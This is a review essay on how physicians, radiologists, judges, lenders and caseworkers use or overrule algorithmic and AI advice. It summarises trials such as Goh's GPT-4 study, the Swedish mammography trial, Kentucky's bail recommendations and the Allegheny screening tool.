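Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

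Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, such as search engines and medical reference sites. The confidence interval ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, so access might have helped somewhat. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, so even an 8-point gain would be only half of its lead.

This trial didn't measure whether doctors reject good advice, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. The physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers gave the model alone the whole case and a prompt that they had refined over several attempts. A physician who asked only about a drug's side effects would never have seen the answer that scored 92%, so she couldn't have rejected it. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting, or ready-made prompts, might help, but the trial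 didn't test this. Nor did it test the other possible explanations that Sánchez lists, including that physicians held on to their first diagnosis and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it.

### Why the result often falls between the two

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. As epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the findings, working together improved results when people were better than the model, but gave worse results than the model alone when the model was better.

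Arithmetic explains the pattern for yes-or-no decisions. A reviewer improves on her own accuracy if more than half of her switches to the algorithm's answer are right, but she improves on the algorithm's accuracy only if more than half of her refusals to switch are right. When the algorithm is more accurate than she is, the second condition is hard to meet and the first is easy, because the algorithm is right in most of their disagreements.

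The reviewer in the earlier example disagreed with the algorithm in 26 of 100 cases and was wrong in 18 of them. If she tossed a coin to choose between the two answers each time they disagreed, she would on average correct 9 of her mistakes and lose 4 right answers. Her score would rise from 80 right answers to 85, halfway to the algorithm's 90, even if she couldn't tell good advice from bad.

Suppose the algorithm improves and gets 97 cases right. It and the doctor now disagree in about 22 cases, and she is right in only 2 or 3 of them. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she gets 88.5 cases right on average. That is better than before, but she is now 8.5 cases behind the algorithm instead of 5. Better software can therefore improve a doctor's decisions and still strengthen the case for letting the software decide alone.

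A doctor can avoid this only if she has information that shows when the algorithm is wrong. The clinical history provides it for some patients, so it matters a lot if AI advice leads radiologists to neglect that history.

### The case against physician review

In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published a study in *Science* that compared o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with hundreds of physicians. In one part, the model and two doctors each read the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency room. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that, with only the information available on arrival, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of patients, compared with 50% to 55% for the doctors. With more information, the model did so for 82% of patients and the doctors for 70% to 79%, a difference that could be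 due to chance.

In another part of the study, o1 scored 89% on treatment plans for five written cases, while doctors using conventional resources scored 34%. The doctors worked separately from the model, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with its advice. Both worked only from text, so neither could see how distressed a patient looked. Newer models have since replaced o1.

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use it. They say AI already outperforms physicians at several cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that physicians are poor judges of when to overrule it. According to Medical Economics, they therefore expect that once AI is consistently better, people who step in to fix its mistakes will probably make its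 results worse.

For the first step, they reviewed research published since January 2024. According to epocrates, one study found that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. For the second step, they cite Goh's trial, as well as research in which 75% of studies of algorithmic advice found algorithm aversion, which was strongest among experts. They also argue that doctors who use AI regularly may lose the skills they need to check it.

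Sánchez describes some early evidence of this loss from a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

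Emanuel and Baker-Butler later added evidence from 461 real visits in a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). An AI system questioned patients through an online chat and recommended treatment, then physicians who could see its recommendations made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Real visits are closer to practice than written cases, but some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the result doesn't necessarily show poor judgement about when to overrule them.

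epocrates notes that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Replies

Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he disagrees about how much of medicine this covers, because doctors do much more than diagnose and choose treatments. The physician Vinay Prasad objects that in the studies where AI wins, a human expert has already assembled and checked the case. If so, a model's score on such cases partly reflects a doctor's work. This objection applies less to the 461 visits, where the AI collected the facts itself.

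In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji raises a different objection, that better diagnosis or record-keeping may not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Doctors' review could therefore lower a score without harming patients, but it could also harm them in ways that no score measures.

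Others would keep doctors in charge even if AI is more accurate. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians must weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Both worked on Goh's trial, and Rodman was also a lead author of the *Science* study, so they aren't dismissing the evidence. But a doctor can be accountable for a treatment decision without revising every diagnosis the AI makes, so their argument doesn't show that reviewing each diagnosis helps patients.

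Software can also be much worse than its users believe. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that outside researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. This is a stronger argument for independent testing than for review by individual doctors, who had used the model one patient at a time without recognising how poor it was.

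### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026. In one group, software scored each woman's mammograms for risk. Radiologists then read the mammograms with the help of the software's marks, one radiologist for most women and two for those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI.

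According to the trial's reports, as cited by Sánchez, radiologists with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so those using AI didn't find more cancers just by calling more women back. They also had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though this could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

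The experiments with wrong suggestions showed that software errors can mislead radiologists. The Swedish radiologists were presumably sometimes misled too, but the benefits outweighed these mistakes. The student pilots likewise did better overall with an aid that sometimes misled them.

The trial doesn't refute the *JAMA* argument, however, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, as the arithmetic also predicts for a doctor who works with better software. Emanuel and his co-authors treat radiology as an exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

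The software in the Swedish trial marked mammograms and also decided how many radiologists would read each one, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from assigning a second radiologist to the riskiest cases. Dividing the work in this way may matter more than showing doctors an answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given the mistakes radiologists make in combining information, most chest X-ray cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to both. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue for separate roles in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

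## How far do judges follow risk scores?

American judges often overrule risk scores and the recommendations that come with them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It is harder to tell whether judges overrule the right recommendations, because nobody can observe how a jailed person would have behaved if released.

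### From a criminal record to a recommendation

More than 40 American counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these into a recommended action, based partly on local resources and how much risk the county will tolerate. The judge sees the PSA results and the recommendation, and can depart from the recommendation.

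*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a simpler checklist that Kentucky used between 2011 and 2013. A court officer interviewed the defendant, totalled the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The officer told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge then decided in a few minutes. From June 2011, judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

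The score predicts risk, while the recommendation also depends on how much risk policymakers consider acceptable. Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which was 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching their existing practice would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points, instead of fewer than 14. A Kentucky judge who believed every prediction could therefore still reject many of the recommendations.

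### Kentucky's 2011 law

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, published the first study of this law in 2018. She found that the law raised the share of defendants released before trial only slightly, and that the effect faded. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a lawyers' organisation, the release rate rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations.

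Albright studied about 131,000 decisions under the same law and found a larger effect on bail. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges excused from money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The two results are compatible because a defendant who can pay a $500 bail goes home whether or not the judge demands it. After this rise, judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

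Judges could already ask for the risk level before the law, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. She compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, when a "moderate" label came with no recommendation, they were already 6.5 points more likely to avoid it. Her first estimate of the recommendation's effect is the difference, 6.2 points, which is large given that only 16% of the group avoided money bail without the recommendation.

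Some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the law made it compulsory. Albright estimates that judges used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, and adjusting for this leaves an increase of 30% to 40% for defendants near the line. She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label, yet their chance of avoiding money bail also rose by about 15 points.

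Her explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that set it. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges wanted to comply with a new law or found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason.

Judges can also rely too much on recommendations, following them even when they are wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which use a formula to recommend a sentence. Some of the recommendations were miscalculated, and judges gave longer or shorter prison sentences as a result.

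In earlier work on the law, Albright found that Kentucky judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Identical recommendations can therefore widen a racial gap if judges accept them more readily for one group.

Kentucky later released some people accused of low-level offences automatically, without requiring money bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that this cut the total hours arrested people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme covered less serious cases than the 2011 law, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that a rule can greatly change detention when it applies without a judge's agreement.

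### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. But the researchers detected no fall in reoffending or in overall incarceration.

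Judges were told that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to an abstract for a lecture by Stevenson (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021). The abstract also reports racial disparities in the scores and in how judges applied them.

Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and the effect in Kentucky also faded, whereas the radiologists who used software to detect blood clots rejected fewer of its flags in the second year. One possible reason, which none of these studies tested, is that judges receive lopsided feedback. A judge who follows advice to release a defendant will sometimes hear that the defendant committed another crime, but a judge who rejects that advice never hears that the defendant would have behaved well. Experience can then make judges more wary of lenient advice even when it is good.

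### The outcomes nobody sees

Court records reveal a judge's mistaken releases but not the mistaken detentions, a gap researchers call the selective labels problem. Researchers can't fill this gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score omits.

Some researchers avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. Albright's study of the 2011 recommendations measures what judges decided, which doesn't require knowing what defendants would have done. Stevenson and Doleac examine reoffending and incarceration across all the cases, which can show whether introducing the scores helped overall but not which sentences were mistakes.

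An experiment can go further if it gives the score to judges in a random half of cases. Take 1,000 defendants in each half, and a judge who releases 750 of them with or without the score. With the score, 610 of the released defendants behave well and 140 do not. Without it, 600 behave well and 150 do not. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would have behaved well if the judge had released them all. But because chance decided who was in which half, the number should be about the same in both. Call it N:

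mistaken detentions with the score = N − 610

mistaken detentions without the score = N − 600

The score therefore prevented 10 mistaken detentions, whatever N is. It also prevented 10 mistaken releases, for 20 fewer errors in all. The experiment shows how much the number of errors changed, but not how many there were.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind from Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received the PSA scores and recommendation in a random selection of first hearings. The judge could release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or require cash bail.

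Imai and colleagues divided defendants into those who would offend only if released, those who would offend either way and those who would not offend at all. This division is useful because bail can prevent an offence only in the first group. But nobody can observe how the same defendant behaves both after release and under bail, so estimating the effect on each group requires further assumptions.

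*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) avoided those assumptions by considering only what defendants would do on a signature bond. It analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The algorithm produced a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it, so the data can be used to count how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge had not seen.

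| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Required cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Allowed a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Required cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge would have agreed with most recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment, without seeing them. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to 76%, which removed roughly one disagreement in five. The judge required cash bail about as often with the PSA as without it, so the advice mostly changed which defendants had to pay.

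Ben-Michael and colleagues found that these changes made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also did not find that the judge was good at identifying which recommendations to overrule.

The researchers then examined how the PSA would have performed without a judge. A judge decided every case in the trial, so the randomised comparison could not measure this directly. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge allowed a signature bond, the records show what the defendant did. The outcome is missing when the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, which happened in 7% to 9% of all cases. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for those defendants. Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge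 did.

Whether the judge alone is preferable to the PSA alone depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly better if an unnecessary bail demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge was better even if an unnecessary demand is only 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence. They could not show that the PSA was better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

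This looks like strong evidence for keeping the judge, but much weaker evidence that the judge predicts better. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Suppose 5 of every 100 defendants would commit a violent crime if released on a signature bond, which is close to the share who were recorded as committing one. Of the PSA's 36 bail recommendations per 100 defendants, at least 31 would then be unnecessary. A judge who required bail from 25 people and missed all five dangerous defendants would make 30 errors, which is still fewer than the PSA. The county could change this result by raising the risk at which the PSA recommends bail.

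Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the best way to combine the judge and the PSA was to show the judge the recommendation only when a defendant has relatively high scores and the flag for violence. This would have reduced errors about new crimes by only one percentage point. The data cover about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county, so the final results could differ.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

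*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang first circulated in 2023, compared judges with an algorithm more fairly by holding the release rate constant. Its data come from a US city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm could release the same number by choosing the 80% with the lowest scores. Judges detain some of those low-scoring defendants, so the misconduct rate if all of them were released has to be estimated. This is possible because some judges release more of the group than others, and the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose 14% of those released miss court or commit a crime when judges release 80% of the group, and 15% do when judges release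 90%. If that trend continues, the rate would be about 16% when everyone in the group is released. If the rate among the defendants the first judge released is 19%, that judge has chosen worse than the algorithm would have.

The last part of that line is an extrapolation. If even lenient judges detain the few low-scoring defendants who are most dangerous, the true figure could be higher than 16%, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

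Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of them overruled it no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges can therefore improve on a risk score, but an average across all judges would hide this.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) also found, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's explanation that judges use recommendations as protection from blame, though judges might have become harsher before an election even without an algorithm.

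### What do frequent overrides mean?

A judge who overrules a recommendation may be making poor use of a score that predicts better than she does, or giving legitimate weight to something the score leaves out. Critics of judges have considerable evidence for the first explanation. Albright cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who calculated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime. Angelova and colleagues also found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though that arrest gave them no information about the defendants in their own cases.

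Judges could reply that the scores measure very little of what matters. A PSA score leaves out a defendant's children and job, and what the victim told the court. Sentencing also depends by law on how much punishment a person deserves. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggested they had other objectives. They were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, in line with a long tradition of treating young people as less culpable. Because age is an important part of a risk score, a judge who follows this tradition will regularly overrule the score, and an evaluation based only on reoffending would count her leniency as a mistake.

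This defence is weaker for bail. Albright describes the legal purpose of bail as setting the least demanding conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. The algorithm predicts roughly these outcomes, so judges have fewer legitimate reasons to depart from it. A preference for caution doesn't explain Angelova and colleagues' results either, because they compared each judge with an algorithm that released as many people as the judge did. A stricter judge would still have matched the algorithm if she had detained the riskiest defendants.

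Their test cannot completely rule out that judges had other aims. A judge who detains a man with a low score because he has threatened his wife may prevent one grave crime but allow several missed court dates by other people. A misconduct rate that counts every failure equally would make that decision look wrong. But such cases are unlikely to explain the results for nine judges in ten, and they wouldn't explain why an unrelated arrest made judges harsher. Most bail overrides in that city were probably poor predictions, but the evidence from Virginia on sentencing is much more favorable to the judges.

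Even well-meant overrides can create a legal problem if judges make them inconsistently. Garrett and Monahan recount in *Judging Risk* that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from up to 66% of recommendations to release defendants. An appeals court agreed that the county's bail system was unconstitutional because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice.

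*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges use pretrial scores, argues that a score which misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the official who uses it. A judge may therefore have reason to ignore a score she cannot explain to the defendant, even if it is accurate on average.

### Language models in court

Most recent studies of language models compare the models' decisions with judges' decisions instead of giving judges advice from a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent and was unaffected by sympathy, which was legally irrelevant but influenced the judges. The model's approach is preferable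 if the goal is to follow the law strictly, but it could be a drawback in decisions where the law allows mercy.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and judges gave. All the models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, but it is better evidence of consistency, because a program that always gave the average sentence would match it perfectly even if every judge was too harsh.

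Models can also do worse than judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an older open model from Meta, the same information that the PSA uses and asked it to decide the Dane County cases. It chose cash bail when it was unnecessary more often than the judge did, even though it was prompted to consider the risk of unnecessary incarceration. Like the PSA, it may have done worse largely because it was stricter than the judge.

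*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial with working judges, which randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality rose slightly.

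These judges mainly used the assistant to clarify points of law and help with drafting. Mehmood and colleagues did not have it recommend verdicts, so there is no measure of how often judges accepted or overruled its advice. A judge could still defer to it, for example by copying a mistaken account of a precedent into a ruling. The fall in appeals is only weak reassurance, because a losing party may be unable to afford an appeal or may not notice the mistake.

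## How far do loan officers and caseworkers follow scores?

How far lenders and caseworkers follow a score seems to depend heavily on what else they know about the case and how easily they can record a different decision. Lenders, like judges, see only some of their mistakes, because they find out which approved borrowers fail to pay but not which rejected applicants would have paid. Lending decisions are easier to experiment on than judges' decisions, though, because a company can change its lending software for a random half of users and count late payments within weeks.

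### A slider for credit limits

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 suppliers that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time. It scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so it could hardly have investigated each one.

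In November 2018 the service gave a random half of the suppliers a slider, initially set at the recommended credit limit. They could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive", and were told by email and in a webinar to do so if they had private information about a customer. The other suppliers saw the limit as a fixed number. They could still lend a different amount, but many needed a credit report to document each loan, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from the recommended limit. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report, so a supplier could reject the recommendation and still have a report that matched the loan.

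Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers gave differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average. The slider increased this gap by about 18 percentage points compared with the other group. For a recommended limit of $90,000, the gap would be about $62,000 instead of $46,000. Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and their total lending hardly changed.

Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts customers owed. A smaller order would therefore have looked like an override. Customers who ordered less should have been about equally common in both groups, so the 18-point difference is more trustworthy than the 51%.

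Suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments over the next two months. The gain came from privately owned customers with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for other private customers or for publicly listed ones. This suggests that suppliers helped when they had information the model lacked. For example, one customer had assured a supplier that it would pay eventually, because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

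The slider led to worse payment when customers had many suppliers competing for their business. Suppliers may have accepted this risk to win sales, since their orders grew by 68% more than the other group's. That is a very large effect for two months, and the order figures came partly from customers' own projections. But if suppliers did accept the risk to win sales, evaluating them only on late payments would treat a deliberate choice as a mistake, as would evaluating Virginia's lenient judges only on reoffending.

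The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports lower credit risk and higher orders with the slider. The experiment shows that suppliers used the advice better, on average, when they could depart from it more easily. It can't show whether people or the model lend better, because both groups combined the model with human judgment. Costello sat on the service's advisory board, and the researchers did not register in advance which kinds of customer they would compare.

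### When loan officers add something

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm's decisions led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also larger where employees' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, as they might if a bonus depended on approving loans.

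Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into figures, such as an impression of the owner's honesty. Officers added less when their interests conflicted with the company's. These findings are a reason not to send every complex application to a person, because the benefit depends on whether the officer has extra information about the applicant.

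According to slides on the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people at the company decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back to make decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluations, officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically. Tian Lu, who worked on the experiment, discusses it in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026). The result suggests that these officers had been relying too much on the AI, though the encouragement could also have helped by making them read each application more carefully.

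### Experiments with lay participants

Professional loan officers are hard to recruit, so many experimenters use members of the public instead. In one study registered in the AEA RCT Registry, researchers planned to recruit at least 200 loan officers, processors and underwriters, but could stop early if two weeks passed without a new recruit.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), online workers read descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted what each would do. They earned $2, plus a bonus of up to $3 for good predictions. One group made their own predictions before seeing the algorithm's advice. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loan applications, though most had little experience with them. When the AI reported high confidence, they relied on it more and found the task less demanding.

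Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the best-known experiments in which lay participants made pretrial and loan predictions with an algorithm's advice. The 2021 survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* lists two 2019 papers by Green and Chen on the subject.

Online workers know only what the experimenter shows them, which is usually the same information the algorithm has. They have no soft information to add, so these experiments probably understate what a good loan officer can contribute. The experiments may also leave out job pressures, such as an angry applicant or a manager's sales target.

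### When a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, whether a credit score is lawful can depend on how far lenders defer to it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits solely automated decisions, but a credit bureau could argue that these limits didn't apply to its scores because a bank made the final decision.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked what SCHUFA held about her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In its defence, SCHUFA said that its customers made the actual decisions.

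The EU's Court of Justice rejected this reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer, continue or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low.

The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. Under the ruling, a score that lenders rely on heavily is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA that authorisation.

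A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores can overstate how far loan officers defer to the scores, because the officers might have refused many of those applicants anyway. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but its loan officers would have refused 60 of those 95 without the score because of their incomes and debts. The score then changed 35 decisions. An applicant cannot tell whether she is one of the 35, because the bank holds the evidence.

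German courts disagreed about who must prove a score's influence. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a lender who pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone shows otherwise. Two months later, OLG Nürnberg, an appeal court, instead put the burden of proof on the consumer in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025).

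*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) explains that, after a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026, courts should presume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must then explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. SCHUFA still won its appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine the four claimants' scores individually. Hubrig objects that people can demand this explanation only after a score has harmed them. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026.

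If a score predicts defaults better than loan officers do, the officers should usually follow it. But under the European ruling, the more they follow it, the stronger the argument that the score is itself an automated decision. A lender could weaken that argument by having officers overrule the score more often, which would help applicants only if the officers chose the right applications for this.

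### Call screeners and a faulty score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hear reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which to pass on for investigation. Starting in August 2016, they also saw a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that estimated how likely the children were to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the software flagged the case for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

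The county later discovered that the software had misread some of the data, often as zero, so some of the scores that screeners saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
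| Correct score called for a flag, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Screener saw a flag | 66% |
| Screener saw a flag that was a mistake | 57% |

The share of all reports investigated stayed at about 45%, so the score mainly changed which families the county investigated. Screeners used the score, but they closed about a third of flagged cases even though doing so required a supervisor's approval.

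The screeners were good at compensating for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they forwarded nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real need rather than merely reproducing what the model would have calculated.

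Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Screeners rejected 43% of mistaken flags, only slightly more than the 34% of all flags they rejected. The other 57% of mistaken flags still led to an investigation, which can be frightening and intrusive for families. Below the top of the scale, screeners showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high.

Even when the screeners compensated well, they may not have suspected a fault. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct data. A screener who weighed both the score and the records would pass on more of the underestimated cases without realising that the score was wrong. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the model's intended output, which could itself be a poor estimate of the danger to a child.

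De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the county adopted the tool. The county investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. Among cases whose correct score was high, investigations rose for both groups, slightly more for white children. Kentucky judges, by contrast, overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

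### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres used a profiling system from 2014 to 2019 that left much less room for judgement. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the system gave each piece of information 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

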